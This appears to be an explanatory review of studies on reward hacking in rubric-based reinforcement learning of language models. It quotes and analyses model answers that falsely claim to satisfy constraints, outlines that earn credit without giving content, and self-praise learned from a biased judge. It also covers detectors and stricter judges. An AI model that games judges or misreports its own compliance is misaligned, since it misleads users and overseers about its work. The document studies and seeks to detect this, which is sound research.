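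The model trained without the added criteria opens with "Here are five number jokes for your kindergarten class that meet your requirements". The first joke is about a "number 5 carrot" that goes to a party. A note in brackets underneath says it mentions the number 5, includes a vegetable and "meets the counting to 10 requirement". The second asks what has three apples and is happy (a basket, with "a core-rect count"), and its note mentions the number, the fruit and the wordplay. In the third, the number 7 counts grapes at a fruit salad bar. The fourth, which is hardly a joke, asks what number you can count to on one hand, and its note fairly calls it "a simple, relatable question for kindergarteners". In the fifth, ten broccoli stalks go to a garden party. The notes on the third and fifth again list the number, the produce and the limit of ten.

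A closing paragraph then begins "I've made sure" and goes through the teacher's constraints. Several of its statements don't match the jokes.

| Statement in the closing paragraph | What the jokes contain |
|---|---|
| Every joke mentions a number between 1 and 10. | True of each joke, but together they use only 3, 5, 7 and 10. |
| About half discuss fruit and vegetables. | False. Four of the five do. |
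| The format varies, to avoid too many knock-knock jokes. | False. All five have the same format, and none is a knock-knock joke. |
| The jokes keep to questions and answers. | True. |

The notes under the individual jokes are mostly accurate. Four of them name a fruit or vegetable, so a teacher who counted them would see that the summary's "about half" was wrong. The two statements about format also contradict each other. The model seems to have based the closing paragraph on the wording of the request rather than on the jokes, though one example can't establish that.

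The model then writes that "Revised joke 2 now mentions the number 3 explicitly", although the original already had the number in both the question and the answer. The new version mentions it three times and makes less sense. The model prints the whole set again, then a third time with all the notes and the closing paragraph restored, and the text breaks off at the start of a fourth. This unfinished ending shows why He and colleagues wanted a criterion about completeness.

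The model trained with the added criteria writes "Here are five number jokes for your kindergarten class", gives five jokes and stops. The teacher could read these out as they are. But the jokes feature a carrot, apples, strawberries, a tomato and broccoli, so all five involve produce when she asked for about half. The added criteria removed the false claim but didn't correct the share of produce jokes. That share rose from four in five to all five, but one answer from each model is too little to show that the criteria made the fault worse. Still, the answer is hard to reconcile with the statement by He and colleagues that, with the criteria in place, the model's responses "truly satisfy the instructions".

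The clean answer is still the better of the two. It is shorter, and it makes no false claim about the balance.

### What the comparison can support

He and colleagues write that the two criteria "fully address this issue in our experiments". They describe the supporting analysis as qualitative and give no narration rate with or without the criteria. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent answers contain no narration, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so it would take 300 such answers to put the rate below 1%. Presumably He and colleagues read far more answers than the two they printed, but they don't say how many.

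The comparison shows more about what changes the habit than about where it began. Both models received the same prompt, whose list of constraints invites narration, but only one narrated, so the prompt's wording can't be sufficient by itself. The narration disappeared when the reward changed, but this doesn't show that the judge's rewards created it, because a penalty would also suppress narration that came from example answers. An answer to the teacher's prompt from Maverick before RIFL would help to separate these explanations, but He and colleagues don't print one.

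### The dragon invitation and the weaker judge

Another pair of answers in the appendices shows the difference the judge makes. One model was trained against the fine-tuned judge and the other against Maverick without fine-tuning, which had agreed with people much less often. Both models were prompted to write an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party in the voice of a friendly dragon, with constraints that included "only 5 exclamation points".

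The model with the weaker judge writes a draft invitation with 14 exclamation marks. Below the draft, the model adds "Total of 5 exclamation points used" and a tally of one triple, one double and three singles. That makes eight marks in five groups, so the model may have been counting groups. It then explains how it will reduce them and rewrites the invitation three times, using 10 marks each time. The text stops as the model begins another version under the words "Revised to meet 5 exclamation points".

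The model trained with the fine-tuned judge writes one invitation without commentary. The invitation has 10 exclamation marks, twice the limit, and its opening paragraph is 34 words long, though the prompt asked for about 50. As with the jokes, the better training removed the talk about compliance, but the model still didn't follow all the instructions.

The long answer can be read more charitably. Llama 4 Maverick doesn't write out separate reasoning before it answers, so any checking has to happen in front of the reader. The checking helped here, since the count fell from 14 to 10 and the rewrites put "dragons" in lower case in the first paragraph, which the prompt had exempted from its rule about capitals. But a parent still can't send out four drafts with a false tally in the middle. A judge that reads all four might also pass the answer on a criterion that only one of them meets, so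 the repetition could be another way to earn credit.

He et al. don't say whether the run with the weaker judge included the two added criteria, which are normally part of RIFL. The effect of a criterion against narration depends on how well the judge applies it. If this run did include the criteria, training still produced this answer even though the judge was explicitly asked about self-evaluation.

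Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a stronger judge reduces reward hacking in general. At regular points in training, they asked three leading models whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of these credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. In about a third of all the mistakes, the judge had treated something absent or unstated as present. A note such as "this joke meets the requirement" could plausibly encourage that error, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

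### What happened to the scores

The AdvancedIF benchmark has 1,645 prompts. Some are single requests, others are long conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and the rest test whether a model follows a system prompt. RIFL raised Maverick's average from 51.4 to 58.1, with the largest gain on system prompts, from 42.4 to 51.5. Newer models score much higher. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats ranked Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 first with 85.0.

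The gain of 6.7 points is good evidence that RIFL improved something, but part of it could come from answers that judge models overrate. The benchmark's judge, o3-mini, receives the same instructions as the training judge, a fine-tuned Maverick, and matches human judgments about as often. Because o3-mini is a different model, a trick that worked only on the fine-tuned Maverick would not have raised the score. On MultiChallenge, which He and colleagues also scored with o3-mini, the model's score rose from 37.4 to 40.3.

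He and colleagues also used IFEval, where programs check the constraints, so claims of compliance can't sway the result. The score rose from 89.9 to 90.0. IFEval was already too easy to tell good models apart, which left the model little room to improve, so the small gain isn't a worrying contrast. The AdvancedIF score of the model trained without the two added criteria would be more useful, but they don't report it, although they ran the benchmark for all three versions of the reward. It therefore isn't known whether that model's "I've made sure" paragraphs would have swayed o3-mini too.

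## Science answers that claimed to satisfy the rubric

Wang, Shi and colleagues report how often models trained on science questions narrate their compliance, and they provide a second opinion on the answers that do. The RIFL study provides neither. Their study, from New York University and Meta, is mainly about how to prepare a model for rubric-based reinforcement learning, and Yun He, the first author of the RIFL paper, is a co-author. They prepared models in two ways, then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, three quarters of the answers from one group contained phrases that vouched for the answer, compared with fewer than one in fifty from the other group.

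### Copying answers or matching probabilities

The questions came from RubricHub Science, a collection of scientific and technical prompts, each with a weighted rubric. One prompt asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Its rubric gives 10 points for stating that the pH changes and is not always 7, 9 for mentioning that the ionisation of water absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be reported with the temperature at which it was measured. The judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion true or false without explanation. The reward was the weighted score from *Rubrics as Rewards*, except that criteria describing faults may have negative weights, which are left out of the denominator. The science rubrics have only positive weights, so their scores run from 0 to 1. If the pH rubric had only these three criteria, an answer that met the first two would score 19/23, or about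 0.83.

A weak model seldom writes a high-scoring answer, so reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained each model, the student, with the help of a larger teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, that could see the rubric. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put the rubrics for science questions into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, and its score rose from 38% to 73%. The student doesn't see the rubric, because a deployed model won't have one.

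On what can be called the copying route, the teacher writes four complete answers to each prompt, and supervised fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce them. Training lowers the quantity

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gave it. The student pays at every token for having found the teacher's choice unlikely.

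On the matching route, the student writes the answer itself. At each token the teacher, which sees the rubric and everything the student has written so far, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to lower is

Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

where q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at that point. It is zero when the two agree. (In practice Wang and colleagues used only the teacher's 256 most probable tokens.) Suppose that the student has written "The pH of pure water is" and gives "7" a probability of 70%. A teacher that knows the rubric might give it 20% and put more on "temperature". Training nudges the student that way, without ever asking it to reproduce an answer that the teacher wrote. The technical name for this is on-policy distillation.

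### Full marks for a missing derivation

Wang and colleagues counted claims by searching answers from different stages of reinforcement learning for keywords and phrases. They looked for mentions of the rubric and remarks about the answer's own correctness, structure, length or numerical content. These categories are somewhat broader than compliance narration, since a remark that the sections have clear labels could count even if nobody had asked for labels.

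At step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of answers on the copying route and 1.7% on the matching route. Qwen3-32B then graded the flagged answers again, this time with an instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 on the copying route and from 0.894 to 0.889 on the matching route.

The figures for the copying route come from 4,096 answers, eight for each of 512 training prompts. Only the 3,082 flagged answers could change, so on average each of them lost

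(0.8297 − 0.4040) × 4,096 / 3,082 ≈ 0.57

which is more than half of the full score. They did not lose everything. Since no answer can score above 1, the flagged answers must have averaged at least 0.77 before regrading and between 0.21 and 0.43 afterwards. Either most of them contained some of what the rubric required, or a minority contained nearly all of it.

Wang and colleagues don't say which student model produced these figures. They trained two on this dataset, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, so it is presumably one of them. A nearby comparison of judges used the 7B model, but these figures may not come from the same model.

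One example of what the search was meant to find is an answer that earned full marks for describing a derivation. The task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system, and its partition function, the sum that makes those probabilities add up to 1. The arrangements had to respect a minimum separation. The printed excerpt states that the partition function comes next and that the final distribution "is derived", but it contains no formula. It also states that the answer is "at least 7000 words long". This is very unlikely to be true, because Wang and colleagues capped science answers at 2,048 tokens in evaluation, or roughly 1,500 words, and the judge's input was limited to 8,192 tokens by default. A word count would have revealed the error. The answer also claims to meet "the rubric criteria", but the model was not shown the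 rubric and so could not check.

A model from the matching route answered the same question and scored 0.648. It wrote the partition function as a sum over arrangements, restricted the sum to those with enough separation, and divided by that sum to get the probabilities. The score may be fair, since the printed excerpts show little more than the textbook definition with the constraint added, but a reader can at least check the formulas.

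### What a wrong score does to training

In the reinforcement learning used here, the model writes eight answers to a prompt, and training makes an answer more probable if it scores above the group's average and less probable if it scores below. One mistaken score shifts the average and so affects the whole group. Suppose seven honest answers score 0.6 each and a hollow one deserves 0.2. The average is 0.55, so training slightly favours the honest answers and discourages the hollow one. If the judge gives the hollow answer 1.0 instead, the average is 0.65, and training discourages all seven honest answers and strongly favours the hollow one. *MetaRubric* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, describes the same reversal and calls the mistake behind it "unsupported judging", meaning credit for information or actions that the answer doesn't contain.

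Once the habit has spread, comparing answers by rubric score stops working in many groups. At step 600 on the copying route, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of the groups. In those groups, an answer with a derivation could not score higher on the rubric than one that only mentioned it. Length penalties might still separate the two, but they don't depend on whether the physics is there.

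Rubric judges mostly err in this way, by accepting too much, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on mistaken verdicts. In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, 1.5% of the science verdicts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a lenient judge closely related to the one in this study, were wrong fails, and about twenty times as many were wrong passes. The rubrics make the problem worse. Mahmoud and colleagues, who also trained on RubricHub rubrics, sorted a sample of 12,956 criteria by type and found that those rewarding an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. "The derivation is provided" is a claim made to fit such a criterion. Wang and colleagues write that they chose Qwen3-32B for practical reasons, including speed, and that a better judge might have changed which behaviours training reinforced.

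### A judge that has to quote

For regrading, Qwen3-32B had to ignore claims that an answer satisfied the rubric and quote a passage in support of each content criterion it marked as met. Wang and colleagues then removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or called for an answer without giving one.

For their final evaluation, they gave GPT-4o-mini a more elaborate prompt, which they print in full. The model receives the answer with numbered lines and judges, for every criterion, whether an ordinary grader would pass it and whether it would still pass once "grader-facing shortcuts" are set aside. One of these shortcuts is "unsupported self-certification", which here includes claims that an answer is well organised or long enough. The prompt also lists remarks aimed at the evaluator, plans for content that never appears, repetition of a criterion's keywords, and padding.

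The prompt also includes safeguards for honest answers. GPT-4o-mini should not mark an answer down for headings, for a summary, or for an outline whose content follows later, and a self-certifying sentence "must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere". It may withdraw credit only if it is highly confident that the answer substitutes a shortcut for the content. Under these rules, the kettle description that ends with "I avoided superlatives" would keep its full score. Because the added line would not change the score, this grading would give a model no incentive to learn the habit, or to drop it if it already has it.

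A program checks that each quotation matches the cited line exactly, including punctuation. This rules out invented evidence, but a judge could still quote an answer's claim of compliance accurately and offer it as support. The judge still has to recognise that a sentence about a derivation isn't a derivation. The figures from the first regrading support this. Qwen3-32B's new verdicts alone lowered the average from 0.8297 to 0.4224, and the quotation check then lowered it to 0.4040, accounting for about 4% of the total fall. Requiring quotations may have had a larger effect than this suggests, since a judge that has to find a passage may notice that there is none. The study doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the warning about claims.

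Quotation works less well for negative constraints, because no single line in the kettle description can prove that superlatives are absent. For these constraints, the prompt lets the judge cite the whole response instead of quoting a line. The check then relies on the judge's general impression in the cases where a model has the most reason to say what it avoided.

### How far apart were the two routes?

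The matching route's steady score is weaker evidence than it looks, because regrading could hardly have changed it. The keyword list flagged only 1.7% of the answers, and each could lose at most 1 point, so the average could not have fallen below 0.877. The other 98.3% kept their scores from the original, lenient judge, so the regrading would have missed any answers that won undeserved credit in ways the list doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues presumably wrote the list after reading answers from the copying route, where the problem was obvious.

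The loss of 0.57 per flagged answer on the copying route is also hard to interpret without a control. A judge that must quote its evidence will probably give lower scores to almost any answer, even a good one. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers from both routes would show how much of the loss comes from this strictness, but Wang and colleagues report no such sample.

Their final evaluation is closer to a fair comparison. GPT-4o-mini used the elaborate prompt to grade every answer to 500 prompts that the models had not trained on, whether or not the answer contained a suspicious phrase.

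| Answers and grading | Copying route | Matching route | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, original scores | 0.830 | 0.894 | 0.064 |
| Training prompts, flagged answers regraded | 0.404 | 0.889 | 0.485 |
| New prompts, every answer graded strictly, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.682 | 0.735 | 0.053 |
| New prompts, every answer graded strictly, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.014 |

The matching route still does better, but only slightly. Its lead of 0.014 with the 7B model is the smallest of the seven gaps that Wang and colleagues report across their three datasets, even though this is the dataset where they found the false claims. If those claims had left most of the copying route's answers without substance, the gap would probably be largest here.

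Wang and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of results. The prompts differ, and the training step may too, but their table of final scores doesn't give it. If those scores come from an earlier step, the claims may not yet have come to dominate the answers. The judges also differ. GPT-4o-mini could withdraw credit only in clear cases and is a lenient grader of science answers, so it may have kept giving credit for claims that Qwen3-32B discounted. Or Qwen3-32B may have become too harsh once it had to quote. Human grading of a few hundred answers would help decide between these explanations, but none was done.

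GPT-4o-mini also scored both the 3B and the 7B model from the matching route above GPT-5 on the science questions. Their answers were longer, and when Wang and colleagues inspected some of the extra text, they found derivations, stated assumptions and checks of units. But it is hard to believe that a 3-billion-parameter model answers science questions better than GPT-5. The scores probably reflect how well an answer fits this kind of rubric more than how good it is.

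The difference in narration is better supported than the difference in quality. It was measured by counting phrases, so a lenient judge could not inflate it, and a few missed wordings would not account for a gap between 75.2% and 1.7%.

### Where the claims came from

Wang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's answers introduced the claims and that reinforcement learning then amplified them because the judge wrongly counted them as evidence. On the matching route, the student never practised on the teacher's complete answers, so it would have picked up fewer claims. None of their experiments isolates this explanation.

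The prompt told the teacher to "Maximize the total score" but also said, "Do NOT mention the rubric, points, or scoring explicitly." Models can follow such an instruction quite well. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B hidden criteria for a research proposal and checked whether its output referred to them. Without safeguards, all 50 outputs did. With each of six safeguards, such as presenting the criteria as the model's own expertise, at most 2 of 50 outputs were flagged, and several of those flags were false alarms. So the teacher may have followed the instruction, and if it did, "The response meets the rubric criteria" must have come from somewhere else.

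But the ban covers only the rubric and the scoring. A teacher could comply with it and still end an answer with "This derivation is complete and correct", and reinforcement learning could have turned that into a more direct appeal to the judge. Counting such endings in the teacher's answers would be a simple test of the whole explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report a count.

Matching doesn't obviously prevent the student from learning to vouch for its own answers. Suppose the teacher would end one answer in ten with a line vouching for it. If the student copies the teacher's answers, about one training answer in ten contains the line. If the student instead learns to match the teacher's probabilities on its own drafts, those probabilities still give a one-in-ten chance of starting such a line at the end of a draft, so training pushes the student to start one. The student practises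 the rest of the line only when it has begun it, so it should pick up the habit more slowly than by copying.

Something similar has happened with other phrases. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained students on their own drafts, using a teacher that had extra text in its prompt. The students sometimes opened with "Based on the text..." although they had no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training suppressed this, but compliance narration often comes at the end of an answer, where this fix wouldn't apply. Rezaei and colleagues found that when teachers reason before they answer, the reasoning could refer to the criteria even when the prompt forbade it, so they trained the student only on the final answer. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), however, the share of a student's outputs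 that revealed the teacher's private information did not grow during training, at least on one test of AI agents.

The most informative comparison would be with a student that had no teacher. Wang and colleagues trained such students, using reinforcement learning from the start, but they don't report a flag rate for them. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also with Qwen2.5-7B, RubricHub rubrics and, in some runs, a lenient judge. They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake, and no category covers claims of compliance. This is weak evidence that a teacher has to introduce such claims, because the categories describe the judge's reasoning and not the wording that misled it. A claim the judge believed could have been counted as "inferred content", the 17.9% of cases in which the judge credited something the answer never stated.

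*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares models trained with different rewards. Before this training, the model ended 10 answers with a summary or self-assessment, one of which explicitly claimed compliance. After training with a reward called Rubric-ARM, there were 133 such endings, and 56 claimed compliance. Another rubric-based reward, Rubric-RM, produced 17 endings and one claim. The study's own reward, whose judge has to support its verdicts with evidence, produced 15 to 23 endings and at most two claims. The choice of reward alone can apparently determine whether a model develops the habit.

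The Rubric-ARM model also failed 63% of the constraints on capital letters. Its score on IFEval, the program-checked test that He and colleagues also used, recovered by 12 points when the graders allowed for an extra first or last line and for bold or italic markup. So the text around the answer broke instructions that the answer itself had followed.

Together, these results make it likely that a judge that believes claims of compliance is enough to produce them, and that imitation can make them appear sooner. How much each contributed when training included copying is unknown. Copying also made the models' output less varied, which may have left reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to find. Other researchers have studied the judge's effect separately by deliberately biasing it.

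Keeping only the teacher's best answers might not prevent these claims if the same judge selects the answers, because it may favor those that say they meet the rubric. Wang and colleagues tried this kind of selection on health questions, keeping either the four highest-scoring or the four lowest-scoring of eight teacher answers per prompt. The two groups of students had similar scores after 300 steps of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the groups differed in how often they claimed to satisfy the rubric.

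### Outlines in place of answers

In a separate run on the copying route, Wang and colleagues dropped the order to maximise the score and asked the teacher for a complete answer that used the rubric. This did not solve the problem. During reinforcement learning, the students' answers increasingly turned into instructions for writing an answer, which also earned credit.

One question was why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, the tidying of scattered files that helps older hard disks. The model replied with a list of things to do: give a quantitative example of how repeated writing shortens a drive's life (under "Wear Leveling"), discuss the effects of defragmentation (under "Performance"), and finally give an answer that "clearly states that defragmentation is unnecessary". The judge gave the reply 30 points out of 30.

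The reply reads much like a rubric. The student had not seen one, but the criteria for science questions are fairly predictable, and a judge that looks for a topic will find it even in an instruction to discuss that topic. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 21.1% of the wrong credits in their study were of this type, where the judge checked only for broad relevance. A reader can gather from the outline that defragmentation is unnecessary, but it leaves out the reasons, which were the point of the question.

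To measure the habit, Wang and colleagues flagged every answer with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The rule is crude, and they note that it also catches legitimate how-to advice. By step 896 it flagged 42.6% of the answers. Regrading that required evidence of the content lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Assuming, as in the main analysis, that only the flagged answers' scores changed, those answers lost about 0.74 each on average, more than the answers with claims had lost. On the matching route the rule flagged few answers and regrading made little difference, although the same caution about unflagged answers applies.

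The two copying runs differ in more than the teacher's instructions, since one figure comes from step 600 and the other from step 896. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the second run produced claims of compliance. Still, the outlines show that a judge that accepts such claims can reward quite different substitutes for an answer. A search for self-certifying phrases would probably have missed the reply about solid-state drives, because the model never claims in the printed excerpt to have explained anything.

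## An experiment that paid a model for praising itself

The science study can't separate what the models copied from what the judge rewarded. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing a habit in advance and rewarding a model for it, in a test environment they call CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). One of the habits they rewarded was self-praise, and the model learned it in both settings they tried.

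The paper's formula for a judge's score adds true quality, bias and noise, but in ordinary training a developer sees only the total. If the average score rises by 0.1, the answers may have improved, or the model may have found something that the judge overrates. Several biases may also affect the score at once. For example, a judge that overrates confident endings may also overrate long answers, and adding a confident ending makes an answer longer.

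### A bonus of half a point

CHERRL adds a bias of known size. Two judges read every answer. One scores it from 0 to 1 against the rubric in the usual way, and the other only checks whether the answer has one chosen feature. The reward is

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5 × b

where J_clean is the ordinary score, and b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if not. Both judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training uses only the total, but the researchers record the two parts separately.

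With the half-point bonus for self-praise, an answer that meets half of its rubric scores 1.0, the same as a perfect answer without praise. The kettle description that said "our finest kettle" scored 0.5 because it broke the ban on superlatives. With the bonus, it could reach 1.0 by adding "This is a crisp, elegant description." The praise doesn't have to be true or mention the ban.

Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group, as in the science study. HealthBench consists of medical conversations written and reviewed by experts, with a rubric for each. VerInstruct contains about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, built it by having a language model list constraints that existing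 answers already satisfied, such as their style.

Besides the bonus for self-praise, the researchers tried bonuses for particular words, blessing phrases (warm or reassuring sign-offs) and a rigid three-part format. They also trained a model on each dataset with no bonus.

The clean judge also makes mistakes. When two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Peng and colleagues found that language models are particularly poor at checking length and keyword constraints, and used programs to check those. CHERRL appears to use the judge for them, so some of its "clean" scores on VerInstruct are probably wrong.

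### When the habit took hold

Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities to date the onset of a habit. The first was the average gap between the reward and the clean score. The bonus is either 0 or 0.5, so an average gap of 0.1 means that one in five answers earned it. The second was how often a pattern-matching program found the habit among answers with a reward of at least 0.99. They defined the onset as the first step at which both quantities, smoothed over five steps, passed set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

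| Training prompts | Rewarded habit | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Blessing tone | 68 | 1.02 |

Self-praise took hold more than 360 steps later than favoured words in both settings, and 392 steps later than the blessing tone on health questions. The choice of thresholds hardly matters here, since the onset of self-praise shifts by at most 14 steps on instruction following and 6 on health across all twelve pairs. The blessing tone on instruction following and the three-part format on health never took hold during training.

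Self-praise appeared before these dates. The researchers read highly rewarded answers from before, around and after each onset, without knowing which period each answer came from. Self-praise was already present in all the instruction-following answers they sampled from 10 to 30 steps before the onset, and in 90% of the health answers. These figures are so high because the sample included only highly rewarded answers, and an answer that met only half of its rubric could get into that group only if it included self-praise. Across all answers, probably fewer than one in six received the bonus at that point.

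Once a habit had taken hold, its frequency rose by at least 40% over the next hundred steps in every run but one. The exception was the three-part format, which Qwen3-4B managed only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly. The model could nearly always praise itself on request, so inability can't explain why self-praise took so long to appear.

### Why self-praise came late

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how seldom self-praise accompanied good answers at the start of training. They count an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5, and use the first 60 steps, before any of the habits had taken hold. The odds ratio in the table is

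OR = (odds of the habit in good answers) / (odds of the habit in poor answers)

Suppose 5 of 100 good answers and 9 of 100 poor ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 5/95, or about 0.053, among good answers and 9/91, or about 0.099, among poor ones. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.53, the figure for self-praise on instruction following. If a favoured word appears in 12 of the good answers and 11 of the poor ones, the ratio is about 1.1.

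When the ratio is 1 or more, the answers that training would favour even without the bonus contain the habit at least as often as the others, so the habit can spread with them. When the ratio is well below 1, the model has to move away from its better answers to get the bonus. The results fit this account, since within each dataset, habits with lower ratios took hold later. But there are only three habits per dataset, and chance alone would produce this order on both datasets one time in 36.

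The size of the bonus is a reason to doubt that the odds ratio explains most of the delay. If good answers in the example above have an average clean score of 0.8 and poor ones 0.3, the 14 answers with self-praise average 0.48 and the other 186 average 0.56. The self-praising answers score about 0.08 lower because they are mostly poor, but the bonus adds 0.5. A self-praising answer should therefore beat most of its group whether it appears at step 5 or step 478.

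Rarity could better explain a long delay, and the odds ratio barely reflects how rare a habit is. A habit found in 5 good answers and 9 poor ones out of 10,000 of each has almost the same ratio as one found in 5 and 9 out of 100. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes, and if one answer in a thousand contains self-praise, most groups of answers contain none. Wang and colleagues suggest that two of the habits never took hold because they were rare. The share of answers containing self-praise in the first 60 steps would help to decide between the explanations.

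They also varied the size of the bonus for two of the other habits. The favoured words reached a fifth of the health answers at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. The three-part format reached a fifth of the instruction-following answers at about step 170 whatever the bonus. If self-praise behaves like the favoured words, a smaller bonus would delay it but not prevent it.

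### What the bonus cost

After training, the researchers tested the models on benchmarks.

| Training prompts | Benchmark | Before training | Clean judge only | With self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | IFBench | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction following | WritingBench | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Health | HealthBench | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
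| Health | Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Health | WritingBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

IFBench comes from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). It has 300 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Python programs check the answers, so praise can't affect the scores. The original model passed 95 prompts, the model trained with the clean judge alone passed 100, and the one trained with the bonus passed 71. Training with the bonus therefore made the model worse at following instructions. The gain of five prompts from clean training could easily be luck, but the gap of 29 between the two trained models probably isn't.

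The praise itself may have caused some of these failures. Wang and colleagues report IFBench's strict score, which checks the answer exactly as written. Pyatkin and colleagues also define a loose score, which allows for an extra first or last line and some formatting. A model that ends its answer as instructed and then adds "This is an excellent response" fails the strict check but can pass the loose one. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, a similar allowance recovered 12 points for the model that had learned to add self-assessments. A loose score for the self-praising model would show how much of the loss came from the added lines.

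The health result is better evidence that self-praise displaced real work. HealthBench's rubrics are mostly about medical content, which an extra sentence at the end wouldn't remove. Yet the model scored 36.1 with the self-praise bonus, against 47.4 with clean training. The other bonuses lowered the score less, to 44.4 for favoured words and 43.2 for the blessing tone.

The content got worse even though meeting one more criterion adds the same amount to the reward with or without the bonus. One possible reason is that GRPO usually takes the difference between each answer's score and the group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the clean scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half of the answers praise themselves. The bonus raises the standard deviation to about 0.27, so a real improvement counts for little more than a third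 as much as before. While self-praise is spreading, training would then mostly favor answers that contain it. The effect should fade once nearly every answer contains praise, so it may explain only part of the decline in content.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests scored by an AI judge, the self-praising model did slightly better after the instruction-following run than the original and two points better than the cleanly trained model. The benchmark missed a large loss of instruction following, and a developer who looked only at its scores would have picked the model that had become worst at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' learned habits misled the judge. But in the health-question setting, the self-praising model scored lower on Arena-Hard than the cleanly trained one, and on WritingBench, which also relies on a model for scoring, it scored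 lower in both settings, so self-praise evidently doesn't raise scores with every AI judge.

### Self-praise on prompts full of constraints

The bonus was for self-praise, which only overlaps with compliance narration, so a plain "I avoided superlatives" might not have earned it.

On the instruction-following prompts, however, the two seem to have gone together. The program that Wang and colleagues used to date the onset of the habit counted declarations of compliance as instances of it. They also gave training logs to seven automatic detectors, without mentioning the bonus, and three described the change in this run in terms of compliance. One called it an "appended compliance assertion". None mentioned compliance in the health run, where the more accurate detectors described answers that end with a self-evaluation. This difference makes sense, because when a request consists largely of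 constraints, claiming to have met them is an obvious way to praise the answer.

CHERRL comes close to directly testing whether rewards produce narration. Rewarding self-praise was enough to make it common, with no new example answers for the model to imitate, and compliance narration apparently came with it. The evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, which the researchers chose because they had limited computing power.

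The experiment can't show that ordinary judges reward self-praise, because the researchers added that reward themselves. The low odds ratios suggest that Qwen3.5-27B itself gave little credit for self-praise, though weak answers may simply have contained more of it. The run without a bonus would be a useful comparison, but the researchers report only its benchmark scores, not how often its answers contained self-praise. Some unmodified scorers do seem to reward self-praise. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a model trained on creative writing whose appended explanations and praise were seven times as long with a conventional reward model as with an alternative, and Wang, Shi and colleagues used an ordinary judge when they found their 75.2% rate of self-certifying answers.

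### Dating the change from training logs

In ordinary training, a developer has no separate clean score that would expose a habit like this, so Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for reward hacking in the training logs. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward at each step, but no information about the bonus. It can read answers, run its own Python analyses and track hypotheses. At the end, it either raises an alert with a date and evidence or raises no alert.

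Running on the model Qwen3.5-plus, the agent placed the start of self-praise at step 482 on instruction following, 4 steps late, and at step 454 on health, 6 steps early. Its errors across all six runs totaled 120 steps. The three-part format accounted for 82 of these, and that habit had spread so gradually that its start is hard to define. Given the same logs, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, made errors totaling 198 steps when it ran on the same Qwen model, and between 269 and 420 with three of Anthropic's own models. With the smallest of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, it dated self-praise on health questions 302 steps too early and described the habit as answers getting longer.

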